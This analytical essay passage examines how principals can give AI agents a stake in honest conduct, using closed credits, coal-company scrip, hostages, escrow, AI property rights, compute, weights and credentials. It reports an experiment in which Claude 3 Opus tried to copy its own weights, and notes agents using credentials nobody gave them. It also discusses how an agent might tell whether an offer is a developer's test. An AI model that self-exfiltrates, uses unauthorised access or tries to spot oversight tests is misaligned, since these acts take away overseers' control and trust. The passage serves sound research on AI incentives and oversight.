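An agent can also be paid on time, but in a currency it can't use elsewhere. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The economy's permeability is how much it and the outside world can affect each other. The paper suggests special currencies for agents as one way to reduce this permeability.

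The proposed boundary is mainly meant to contain accidents. Automated trading appears to have set off a sudden market collapse in the "flash crash" of 2010, and a separate currency might stop a similar failure among agents from spreading to everyone else. The boundary would also make it harder for an agent to leave with its savings.

Perrault and Wilder's models valued credits that bought nothing, but a principal that wants a dependable stake will probably have to offer something the agent can use. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tying agent currencies to shared computing resources, because agents can use more computation to solve harder tasks.

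A locked balance is worth less the more slowly the agent can spend it. Suppose the purchasing agent can use 4 extra credits a month. A balance of 12 would take three months to spend and, at a discount factor of 0.9, would be worth only 9.8 today. To create a stake worth 12, the manufacturer would need just over 15 credits in the account. A balance of 120 would be worth about 34, and no balance could be worth more than 36. *Redeemable Platform Currencies* (You and Rogoff, 2019) finds the same problem for companies that sell credits for use on their own websites. Customers will hold more than a modest number of credits only if they get them at a discount, and the discount has to grow with the number.

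Some leakage is unavoidable. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They expect some exchange between agent currencies and ordinary money, limited by rules and perhaps human oversight.

The exchange rate then determines the size of the stake. If an agent holds a balance *B* and can turn each credit into *e* units of outside money, it loses

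*F* = (1 − *e*) · *B*

by leaving. An agent with 30 credits and an exit rate of 0.6 loses 12. The whole balance is not at risk, because an agent that plans to take a bribe can convert its credits first. A limit on monthly conversions would slow it down and might give the manufacturer some warning.

Airlines restrict transfers of miles with both a price and a limit. According to You and Rogoff, United let customers transfer up to 15,000 miles a year to other people, for 1.5 cents a mile plus $35. Americans held about 20 trillion airline points worth somewhat over $200 billion, or roughly a cent each, so transferring a mile cost more than the average point was worth.

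Unlike airline customers, agents have a way around such limits. If the purchasing agent can spend its credits on any computing it likes, it can produce something outsiders will buy, such as software, and keep the proceeds elsewhere. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to restrict what the agent computes, which would make the credits less useful and the agent's stake smaller.

Other firms can also start accepting the credits. The Chinese internet company Tencent introduced Q-coins in 2002 for purchases on its own platform, but many other online sellers and game companies came to accept them. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls, so a manufacturer can't count on its credits staying worthless elsewhere.

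Closed credits can benefit the agent as well. Brunnermeier and Payne (2023), in *Platforms, Tokens, and Interoperability*, model an online marketplace that issues its own tokens and runs the ledger that records them. The marketplace can lend to sellers who have no collateral and can't be sued, because it deducts the repayment automatically when they make a sale. If a regulator lets users choose which of their records to take to a competing platform, borrowers leave their debts behind, and the marketplace stops making such loans. Bulow and Rogoff's borrower left its debts behind in much the same way, by moving its money abroad. As with Rwanda's coffee farmers, having fewer alternatives may help an agent get an advance.

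The marketplace in this model can also charge sellers for converting tokens to money. A high charge makes it expensive for a competitor to lure sellers away, but it also discourages them from joining. The marketplace prefers a lower charge when sellers compare terms more closely. Software agents could compare terms very closely, so a manufacturer whose credits converted to money at a poor rate would probably have to pay them more credits.

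Even a principal with no fear of cheating has a motive to pay in closed credits. You and Rogoff find that a company generally earns more from credits that customers can't resell, because it doesn't have to compete with a resale market. Rogoff (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for the vast majority of loyalty points in *Market Power and Loyalty Redeemable Token Design*. An agent therefore learns little about a principal's intentions from an offer of closed credits.

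### Coal companies and their scrip

For decades, American coal companies issued scrip, in the form of paper coupons or metal tokens, for use at the company's own store. The evidence suggests that scrip had a weaker hold on miners than its reputation implies. A popular song about a miner who owed his soul to the company store made scrip a symbol of captivity.

Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, found that scrip in the early 1900s was an advance on wages, and that miners received the rest in cash on payday. They were not usually in debt to the store. Boyd, citing Fishback, reports in *The Company Town* that companies seldom carried a debt for longer than two weeks and that most miners had no more than 60% of their pay deducted. Scrip was therefore a poor way to lock up savings, because miners could save in cash.

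The companies could lend safely because they paid late. The Stearns company in Kentucky paid every two weeks and, as the National Park Service's *Scrip* explains, took the advance out of the next pay packet. A miner who left early would forfeit wages he had already earned. This fits Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem, in which credit extends only as far as the lender's power to penalise. The Stonega mines in Virginia lacked that power over men who had not yet started work, because the company owed them no wages that it could keep. Fishback's records show that 16% to 37% of the men who came to the mines on transportation between 1910 and 1923 left without doing any work, often for other mines.

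Scrip also left the company's stores. In West Virginia in 1908, saloons and independent shopkeepers bought it for 65% to 85% of its face value. A miner who sold his scrip therefore lost 15% to 35%, so a balance would have to be between 34 and 80 to create a stake of 12. Miners often sold because they wanted cash for services the company didn't provide. Most companies banned these sales, and Kentucky passed a law against transferring scrip in 1932, with little effect. In 1939, the Stearns stores took in only 43.5% of the $796,000 in scrip the company had issued.

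Outside merchants accepted Stearns scrip because they trusted the company's finances. The same can happen when a principal pays an agent in credits that the principal issues. The agent will value the credits only if it believes the principal will honour them, but if outsiders believe this too, they may accept the credits, and the agent can then leave without losing much.

Companies had limited power to overcharge people who used scrip. In the early 1920s, food at company stores in southern West Virginia cost 4.2% more than at independent stores. Fishback argues that competition from other mines and shops kept the difference small, and that isolated mines with more expensive stores may have had to pay higher wages. If the labour market for agents is equally competitive, the manufacturer will have to pay a higher wage if it uses closed credits.

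Boyd's own evidence is less favourable to the companies. Food prices were as much as 15% lower in districts where few miners lived in company towns, and real incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70% higher. Boyd suggests that miners could move easily between mines within a district but not between districts, so competition protected them only locally. The price comparison covers only food, and the districts may have differed in other ways that affected wages.

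Company housing probably did more than scrip to keep miners in their jobs. Leases often lasted only as long as the job, the usual notice was five days, and companies evicted strikers. A miner could sell his scrip to a saloon at a discount, but he didn't own his house and so couldn't sell it. The purchasing agent is in a similar position because it doesn't own the servers it runs on.

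## Protecting the agent's stake from seizure by the holder

The threat of a loss makes a party behave better only if good behaviour would prevent the loss. A coal miner living in a company house, for example, would lose the house if he went on strike, but also if the mine laid him off.

In the purchasing case, a balance of 12 units filled the gap between a bribe of 30 and the 18 in future income that the agent would lose by taking it. Suppose the agent sees a one-in-four chance of losing the balance even if it stays honest. Honesty then saves only three-quarters of the balance, or 9 units, and the agent takes the bribe. The manufacturer would need a balance of 16 to get the original effect. If *p* is the chance that a cheating agent loses its stake and *q* is the chance that an honest one does, a stake of *F* adds only

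(*p* − *q*) · *F*

to the agent's reasons for honesty. An agent that expects to lose the stake either way will ignore it, however large it is. A principal that keeps whatever it seizes also has a motive to raise *q*, which is why a seizable stake added as much to the manufacturer's temptation as to the agent's expected loss.

### Hostages

Economists use the word "hostage" for something valuable that a party puts at risk to guarantee its own conduct. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished commitments from threats. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments, but commitments are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, while threats are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. A balance that only the agent can lose looks more like a threat, but it becomes part of a commitment when the manufacturer also puts something of its own at risk.

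A stake of 30 units held by a third party would keep the agent honest even in a month known to be the last, but the manufacturer could still gain 10 units by selling the agent's notes. If the manufacturer also deposits 10 units, neither side gains by cheating, even with no future business to protect.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) describes a case in which one party decides whether to trust another, which then decides whether to honour that trust. If they deal only once and the second party would gain more by cheating, the first party expects to be cheated and refuses to deal, though both would have gained from an honest exchange. The second party can prevent this by posting a hostage beforehand, which it loses only if it cheats. If the hostage is worth more to it than the extra gain from cheating, it will stay honest, and the first party, knowing this, will agree to deal.

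In this model, the party that receives the hostage gets nothing from keeping it. Raub's employment examples show why that matters. An employer that pays to train a recruit may fear that the recruit will soon take the new skills elsewhere. The recruit could sign a contract to repay part of the training cost if they left early, or could buy a house near the office. Either would make leaving early expensive, but the employer would receive money only from the repayment, so only the repayment gives it a reason to drive the recruit out.

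The best hostage for preventing abuse is therefore valuable to the giver and worthless to the holder. But such a hostage cannot compensate the employer for losses the agent causes. If the purchasing agent pads an order and a third party destroys the agent's balance, the manufacturer has still overpaid for the goods.

The holder can also misjudge what the hostage is worth to the giver. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, describes how King Stephen took John Marshall's son William as security for a promise. Instead of keeping the promise, John prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat. A manufacturer that threatens to shut down its agent might similarly overestimate what the agent would lose if the agent regards a surviving copy as itself. The manufacturer may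 also be unwilling to carry out the threat if it depends heavily on the agent.

Raub adds that posting a hostage can reveal something about the giver. An employee who buys a house near work probably isn't expecting a better offer from another city. A balance that the manufacturer withholds on its own terms reveals much less about the agent, because the agent didn't choose to put it at risk.

### When partners exploit a commitment

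Rokkan, Heide and Wathne (2002), in *Credible Commitments in Interfirm Relationships*, tested whether firms take advantage of partners that have made investments specific to the relationship. They questioned both sides of 198 relationships between manufacturers of building materials and independent distributors, and compared how much the distributor had invested in this way with how opportunistically each side said the manufacturer behaved.

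In line with hold-up theory, they expected larger investments to invite more exploitation, but they predicted the opposite in two situations. The manufacturer would protect a profitable partner if the firms expected to keep dealing with each other indefinitely. It would also refrain from exploiting the other firm if the two had developed a norm of solidarity, meaning a willingness to work for their joint benefit. The results strongly supported these predictions, although buyers and suppliers differed in what they reported.

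The survey is better evidence about holders of stakes than the coal contracts, because it measured misconduct directly. It still relies on firms' judgements of themselves and each other, and distributors may invest more in manufacturers they already trust. These firms could also, in principle, sue each other.

The finding suggests that an AI agent's stake is most at risk when the manufacturer is planning to replace it, because the prospect of future work no longer protects the balance and very little else does. Solidarity is a less promising safeguard, since it grows out of a shared history and the manufacturer's staff may feel none towards software.

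### Who should hold the stake

Several arrangements can prevent the manufacturer from seizing the purchasing agent's balance, or make seizing it unprofitable. Under each, the agent must either trust someone else or trust the manufacturer with less.

| Arrangement | What protects the agent | Whom the agent has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party escrow | The manufacturer can't reach the balance | The escrow company, and whoever decides that the agent has cheated |
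| Destruction on breach | Nobody profits from the agent's loss | Whoever decides that the agent has cheated, and anyone who could divert the balance first |
| Mutual deposits | The manufacturer also loses money in a dispute | The holder of the deposits, and the manufacturer's wish to recover its own |
| A trust | A trustee has a legal duty to follow the trust's terms | The trustee, and someone with the legal standing to sue the trustee |
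| Short payment cycles | The manufacturer never owes much | The manufacturer, for a few days at a time |

Escrow shifts the temptation to seize the stake unfairly from the manufacturer to the escrow company. If the manufacturer brings it hundreds of accounts, the escrow company has more reason to please the manufacturer than to please any single agent. It also has to decide whether an order was padded, which is harder than deciding whether a parcel arrived.

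Automatic destruction removes the profit from a false accusation, but an honest agent can still lose its stake by mistake. Raub's fuller model includes failures that are nobody's fault, such as a newly trained employee falling ill. If there is a 5% chance each month that a server failure will look like cheating, an honest agent with a stake of 12 loses an average of 0.6 a month, and the manufacturer may have to raise the agent's pay by that amount.

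With mutual deposits, each side might put up 12, and the holder would return the money only if both approved the month's work. The manufacturer could then no longer threaten to forfeit the agent's deposit without forfeiting its own. But punishing a padded order would also cost the manufacturer 12, so it might prefer to approve the work. An agent that foresaw this would take the bribe. If the manufacturer's deposit were smaller, it would lose less by complaining, whether honestly or dishonestly. An independent auditor would solve the problem if both sides could trust it.

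Courts already know how to supervise trustees, which is an advantage of using a trust. The agent couldn't sue a trustee who emptied the fund, but a charity named as the beneficiary could. This arrangement would suit an agent that cared about the charity's work, as Claude 3 Opus may have cared about the causes it chose in the donation experiment.

Short payment cycles require no outsider. If the manufacturer paid the agent weekly instead of monthly, it would never owe the agent more than about 2.5 units. But the agent would then forfeit no more than that by cheating, so weekly payment limits seizure by removing most of the stake. It works best where the agent's future income already outweighs the bribes it is likely to receive.

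### An agent that cannot sue and may not believe

The manufacturer could open a bank account for its agent, transfer the 12 units and hand over the password. But the agent cannot own the money or sue if someone freezes the account, so it would have good reason to doubt that the balance was worth 12 unless it could spend the money at once.

New property laws might not remove that doubt. People defend one another's property partly because they fear theirs will be taken next, but seizing an AI agent's property may not raise that fear, since a rule can easily protect people and exclude machines. They may also see nothing wrong with taking money from software, and may expect to lose little by it because few of them yet depend on trading with AI agents.

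The agent may not know whether the account exists. A developer can give a model a false belief by training it on invented documents, and whoever runs an agent can feed it false tool results. An offer may also be a test, after which the developer retrains any model whose answer reveals unwanted goals. An agent that suspects this has a reason to turn down a genuine deal.

An agent can reasonably set aside the possibility that everything it knows is false, since it could do little about that, but it still has to judge whether a particular offer is real. An agent that works on AI research might know how difficult the evidence would be to fake, and could try planting false beliefs in a copy of itself to find out. But someone could falsify those experiments too, and current models have no source of information that their developers can't tamper with. Creating one would make safety testing harder,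 because developers use some of the same tampering techniques to test models without the models noticing.

A larger promise can offset some of this doubt. If the agent sees a 50% chance that the manufacturer will pay, a promise of 24 is worth 12 to it. But the extra 12 may use up all the manufacturer hoped to gain, and no promise is large enough for an agent that puts the chance at zero.

The form of payment can help more than the amount. Payments differ in how freely the agent can spend them and in how much lasting influence they give it. Money and general-purpose computing time are useful for almost any goal, so most agents should prefer them to restricted payments, such as a donation to an approved charity or time on a favourite kind of work. Freedom to spend matters less to an agent that can't use the money before someone takes it, or that wants only something its developer can supply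 directly. Payments that combine this freedom with lasting influence are the riskiest for people, because an agent could use them to gain power.

A restricted payment is easiest to make credible when the agent uses it up immediately, because the agent can check that it has arrived and nobody can take it back. But such a payment is a poor stake, since the agent has nothing left to forfeit once it is used. The manufacturer then has to rely on the agent wanting more of these payments.

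### Why a confined AI might obey

Giving AIs legal rights would protect their stakes more directly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask which rights would make violent conflict between humans and AIs less likely. Their argument concerns future systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. They consider today's systems too weak to be a strategic threat, so the argument doesn't apply to the purchasing agent yet.

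They start with a world in which AIs have no rights. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

Suppose the law now forbids people to delete, permanently shut down or reprogram an AI without good reason. Its owners can still make it work for them all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. The payoffs change as follows, with the AI's first:

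| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting whatever the AI does, getting 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks and 3,500 instead of 3,000 if it obeys. An exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one in the table. The AI's payoff from attacking serves as its outside option, and it gets slightly more by obeying.

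The law has in effect transferred 1,500 from humans to the AI. The transfer has to exceed 1,000, or the AI will attack, and stay below 2,000, or humans will prefer to ignore the AI, which then does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein then lower the payoff for a lone attacker from 5,000 to 3,999. A transfer of more than 1,000 now leaves humans with less than 2,999, so they would rather not exploit. No transfer satisfies both sides, so the peaceful equilibrium disappears. In general, it exists only if the lone attacker's payoff is above 4,000, the sum of the 1,000 from fighting and the 3,000 from mutual peace.

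Confinement could restore the equilibrium. If the AI could expect only 500 from an open conflict, any transfer between 500 and 999 would work, even with the lower figure of 3,999. A worse outside option reduces the transfer needed to keep the AI obedient, just as it reduced the amount needed to keep the purchasing agent honest.

Salib and Goldstein distrust this kind of peace even where it exists, because humans stay safe only as long as they keep exploiting the AI. Treating it more kindly would put them in danger. Every unit they grant the AI is also a unit they lose, and confinement doesn't make their promises more credible, so the AI has reason to expect that they will eventually take back what they grant. If AIs are growing stronger, humans may also be tempted to strike while they still can.

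### Contracts and property as something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Both sides gain from such a trade, so people would have a continuing reason to honour the rights that make it possible. Courts could enforce many small bargains of this kind, but not a contract against war, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it.

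In the model, each trade gives each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write in a footnote that it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is too optimistic, because at a discount factor of 0.9 per trade, even an endless series of trades would be worth only 30. The argument can still work if trades are frequent. If 0.9 is the factor for a whole month, about 167 trades a month would be enough. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, and in practice the result depends on how the gains from trade compare with what one side could seize.

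Contracts also depend on the other two rights. Without property rights, anyone could take what the AI had earned, and if people could destroy it with impunity, their offers would amount to threats. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and forced its victims to surrender all their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

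With these rights, the purchasing agent could sue if the manufacturer simply wiped its balance. The manufacturer could still claim that the agent had padded an order, and the court would have to decide whether that was true. These rights would therefore protect wages already due better than a stake that depends on good conduct.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs with property would have more to lose from a revolution. Alaska's private and state-owned wealth totals roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and economic activity would collapse. AIs that seized human property would likewise have to wonder which of them might lose their own property next.

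The agent's property is an unusually good hostage because the loss would follow from the rebellion itself, so nobody would need the ruthlessness King Stephen lacked to impose it. But while property gives the agent a stake in the legal system, it does nothing to tie the agent to one principal. A purchasing agent with its own savings could take them to the competing manufacturer, or add a supplier's bribe to them.

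Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people having something that AIs want to buy. They concede that rights would bring no safety if human labour lost its value and AIs already had the resources they wanted. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) discusses the related claim that rights fail once AI is independent of people. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human labour keeping its value, because even people who lived entirely off their investments would be part of the same property system as AIs. Assadi also expects rights to improve AI itself. If AIs earned wages, companies would have to persuade them to repay the cost of their training, which would give companies a commercial reason to train AIs that wanted to repay it.

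Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rights. AIs might also agree to respect only one another's property. This last possibility is the most awkward for the argument, because if people can rob AIs without endangering their own savings, AIs may be able to rob people just as safely. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that denying AIs rights would make this one more dangerous. Slave revolts in ancient Rome and Haiti, for example, led to indiscriminate killings of free people.

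An example from Assadi shows that legal promises can do little to protect the weaker side. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's government took their land anyway. Assadi considers this a damaging mistake because it gave other Native American nations less reason to trust American offers, but that consequence did not save the Cherokees' land.

Rights can also make AIs more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI could use its earnings to prepare an attack, and suggest that it should lose its rights if it used its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They would also deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, or to comprehensive privacy. These conditions make the AI's rights a stake, and the AI would have to trust governments not to confiscate its rights on a pretext.

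According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), other critics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, fear that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. The paper replies that American law could allow a reversible suspension that preserved the system's weights and current state, much as it allows quarantine. Suspension is also better than deletion for keeping an agent honest, because an agent that expects deletion has nothing left to protect, and suspension lets it keep its stake and resume work later.

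### The moral objection to confinement

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares today's approach to AI safety with telling an intelligent being to adopt its designers' values or be destroyed. A human given that choice would feel mistrust, and Sekatskaya sees no reason to expect wholehearted agreement from an AI. The threat works only if the AI values its survival and its designers always have more knowledge and power than it does, an advantage Sekatskaya doubts they can keep.

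In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own weights to another machine 35% to 80% of the time in one setting, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about new training goals. The researchers had given the model an unusual opportunity to escape. The threat was to its values, and the model had no savings to lose. Still, the result suggests that a threat can itself make leaving more attractive. A principal that counts only what the agent would lose by leaving would miss this effect.

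Sekatskaya's objection is moral as well as strategic. An AI that acted for reasons and had a stable character of its own would be a free agent, and forcing new values on it would be manipulation. Sekatskaya compares the claim that such an AI is its developer's property to a slave owner's claim about enslaved people, and argues that the law should protect it from interference without its consent. Sekatskaya considers current models only "emergent agents", so the full objection applies to their successors.

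Salib and Goldstein don't base their case on moral status, because philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness is and which systems could have it. They suggest that the right to make contracts might serve an AI's welfare better than protections designed for that purpose, since the AI may know best what is good for it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted by Alexander and Simon, says the corporate model "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder", because a government can dissolve a corporation.

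Granting AI systems personhood also raises moral objections. Alexander and Simon cite Joanna Bryson's argument that granting personhood to robots dehumanises people, and they don't think that current language models qualify as natural persons. Personhood would still allow some forms of confinement. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that it would not entitle an AI to roam free, any more than it entitles a human to.

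How strong a complaint the agent has depends on what the principal threatens to take. The purchasing agent's credits are a bonus that the manufacturer never had to offer, so an agent that loses them for taking a bribe has little to complain about. It has a better complaint if the manufacturer makes its notes unreadable elsewhere, because that harms it even if it has always been honest. The hardest cases involve things that matter a great deal to the agent and cost the principal almost nothing, which might include storing the agent's memory after a project ends. A threat to erase that memory could be very effective, but if an agent's interests count morally at all, the manufacturer should probably keep the memory however the agent behaves, which means giving up the threat.

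## Compute, model weights, memory and credentials

A threat to erase an agent's memory has little force if the agent can easily rebuild that memory. More generally, the force of a threat to withhold a resource depends on whether the agent can take the resource with it, how hard it would be to replace elsewhere, and whether losing it would hurt the agent's aims.

Suppose the manufacturer gives its purchasing agent computing time and counts it as $2,000 of the agent's monthly pay. A competitor offers $2,000 in cash instead, and the same computing time costs $2,200 on the open market. Leaving would cost the agent only $200 a month, because the competitor's cash would cover the rest of the replacement.

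The agent could also do without. If the computing time is worth only $2,050 to it, it will keep the $2,000 and be $50 worse off. Let *r* be the cost of a replacement, *v* the most the agent would pay for one, and *m* the money it gets in place of the resource. An agent that can't take the resource with it loses

min(*r*, *v*) − *m*

The loss can never exceed *r*, however valuable the resource is.

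At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, $200 a month is worth $1,800 today, so having to spend $1,800 once to rebuild a resource would deter the agent from leaving as much as losing $200 a month would. An honest agent gets an escrow balance back when the relationship ends, but it still has to pay to rebuild the resource. If the project is about to close, cheating only makes the agent pay that cost a few weeks sooner.

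### Renting computers

Losing its computing time would matter most to an agent that left to run its own projects, because a new principal would supply servers.

Rented computing time is close to a commodity, a good that is much the same whoever sells it. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers post for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. An agent that loses one set of servers can therefore rent another, if it has money and a provider will accept it as a customer.

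The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) takes the preliminary view, in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), that computing power may still lack the standard units and trading volume that a futures market usually needs. Buyers and sellers agree most prices in private, and prices vary widely between providers, regions and types of contract. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, planned an October launch for contracts on the rental price of two Nvidia chips. The CFTC has since extended its review twice. According to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), trading may not start before early 2027.

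These doubts matter less to a departing agent than to a futures trader, since the agent only needs a machine that is good enough. But the planned contracts would have let someone backing the agent hedge the cost of computing up to three years ahead. The agent also can't stockpile computing time before it leaves, because an unused hour on a chip is lost. It can only save the means to buy more.

Supply can also tighten quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If the manufacturer had rented one chip for its agent at the October price, an agent that left in March would have paid about $475 a month more to rent one itself.

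The manufacturer would have made leaving costly without meaning to. But it could have sublet the chip at the new price, as SemiAnalysis heard some renters were doing, so by letting the agent keep the chip at the old rate, it gives up the same $475 that the agent gains. In the joint condition, this works exactly like a pay rise.

Compute was scarce as well as expensive that spring. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or the next model up, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Most large specialist providers also prefer contracts of at least a year, which an agent can't sign in its own name.

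The shortage hasn't affected all chips equally. Sarı's median price for the newest group rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changed over the period, so these aren't price changes for identical machines. Still, leaving has become cheaper for an agent that can run on old hardware and more expensive for one that needs the latest chips.

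Controlling computing time keeps an agent from leaving only where supply is short or the agent needs permission to buy. A seller that requires customers to identify themselves can refuse an agent with no human behind it, whatever the agent offers to pay. But one seller's refusal does little to hold the agent if it can try another.

### Skills that someone else holds

Economists usually assume that a worker's skills leave with the worker. Hart and Moore's *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994) builds a theory of lending on that assumption. An entrepreneur borrows from an investor to pay for a project but can walk out at any time. The investor can then take the project's machines but not the entrepreneur's skill, which is inalienable, meaning that nobody can transfer it.

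In an example from Hart and Moore's 1991 working paper, an entrepreneur and the machines together earn 10 a period, and the machines earn nothing without the entrepreneur. The entrepreneur can agree with investors to work for 2 and hand over 8 for one period, because an entrepreneur who refuses to pay at the end of it loses the whole 10. They can't make the same agreement for two periods, because at the start of the second the entrepreneur can threaten to quit, and bargaining raises the wage from 2 to 5. Investors foresee this, so some profitable projects never get funding.

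The wage reaches 5 because the investor has no alternative. Hart and Moore mention that the investor might instead bring in a new entrepreneur. If a newcomer left the investor with 7 after wages, the original entrepreneur would have to match that and could keep only 3. If a newcomer left the investor with 9, the original entrepreneur would gain nothing by threatening to quit.

A hosted AI agent is close to that last position. Its model runs on someone else's computers, and most of its skill is in the weights stored there. Unlike an entrepreneur, an agent that quits leaves that skill behind, and the manufacturer can have a new copy working the same day.

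The agent can still refuse to work, or work badly, so its skill remains partly inalienable. A fresh copy may not help, because it has the same weights and might object to the same task or hold out for the same pay. Another developer's model would be a safer replacement.

In the example, hosting could let the manufacturer keep its agent's wage at 2 indefinitely. But as with the earlier pay cut, the agent would then have little reason to refuse a bribe.

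But hosting doesn't tie the agent to one principal. The developer that trained the model usually keeps the weights and sells access to anyone. If the agent moves to the competing manufacturer, its new principal can rent the same model at the same price, so replacing the weights adds no cost. The first manufacturer could pay the developer to refuse the competitor, but the developer would want at least the value of the lost sales.

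Nobody can withhold the weights of a model that is free to download. Hadfield and Koh note that some developers release such "open weight" models, which users can run on their own computers and modify. These models also limit how much an agent loses when it is denied other weights. If an agent could earn 10 a month on its own weights and 9 on the best free model, losing its weights would cost it 1 a month.

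That figure applies only if the agent cares about its earnings, or about projects that a different model could continue. An agent that cares about its own survival may not regard another model as a replacement at any price.

### Memory and tuning

Knowledge that an agent picks up on the job takes longer to replace than the model it runs on. Storing that knowledge in a special format, as the manufacturer might have done with the supplier notes, does little to keep it from being moved, because an agent that can read its notes can restate them in plain words for any other model. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to control where the agent can send the notes.

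An agent loses little by leaving notes behind unless they would be useful elsewhere and hard to replace. It could copy the manufacturer's part numbers and approval rules in seconds, but a competitor would have no use for them. General advice on negotiating would be useful anywhere, but the competitor can get much of it from a fresh copy of a good model. A list of suppliers that deliver late meets both conditions, because it is valuable to any firm that buys from them and no model comes with it.

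Tuning means training a finished model further, for example on the manufacturer's past orders. The result may be a small file of adjustments that works only with the model it was made for. When developers sell tuning as a service, customers can often use the tuned model but not download it, so neither the manufacturer nor the agent can take it elsewhere. The manufacturer still has the old orders and can pay to tune another model on them. The agent may have no copy of those orders, but a competitor has past orders of its own that could be used for tuning.

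The loss from leaving memory behind also shrinks as the agent relearns. Without its notes, the purchasing agent expected to earn 6 a month from the competitor that advertised 12, compared with the 10 it was already earning. But it would start taking new notes on its first day. Suppose it needs three months to relearn the suppliers and then earns the full 12. It would give up 4 a month for three months, worth just under 10 today at a discount factor of 0.9, and then gain 2 a month permanently, worth about 13 today. It would therefore leave, even though it can't take its notes. If relearning took four months, it would narrowly prefer to stay.

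Notes also go out of date. Hart and Moore find that repayments can stretch further into the future when a project's assets last longer, which fits practitioners' advice to make long-term loans against durable collateral. By that standard, a file of this month's prices is poor collateral for an agent's good conduct, because the agent would soon have to replace it anyway.

### Logins that expire

A credential proves to a computer system that its holder may use the system. An agent that leaves can easily take a password with it, because a password works for anyone who knows it until somebody changes it. Newer kinds of credential are harder for a departing agent to keep.

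A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, after which the agent must request another. The manufacturer can end the agent's access by refusing the next request. The issuer can cancel a revocable credential sooner, but this works only if the systems that accept it check for cancellations. A key-bound credential works only with a matching secret key. A security chip can hold that key and use it to sign requests without releasing it, so if the agent copied the credential to another machine, the copy would not work.

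The United States is still working out how to apply such methods to AI agents. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify agents, check that they are genuine and control what they do, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A public comment by astral100 (2026) describes the draft as focused on standards that businesses already use, such as OAuth 2.0, which gives a program a limited token instead of its user's password.

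According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.

An agent that moves to a new principal loses almost nothing by giving up its old logins. Expiring credentials are more useful for limiting what the agent can gain by cheating. Suppose a supplier would pay a bribe of 30 for ten padded orders. If the agent's permission to order lapses after three orders unless a person has checked them, the supplier can count on only three and might offer 9. The agent would refuse a bribe of 9 even if its pay and its prospects elsewhere stayed the same.

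In safety tests, AI agents have sometimes used credentials that nobody had given them, so a principal can't assume that an agent's access is limited to the logins the principal issued.

Expiry also gives the manufacturer power over an honest agent, since the manufacturer can refuse to renew a login as easily as it can wipe a balance.

### Names and track records

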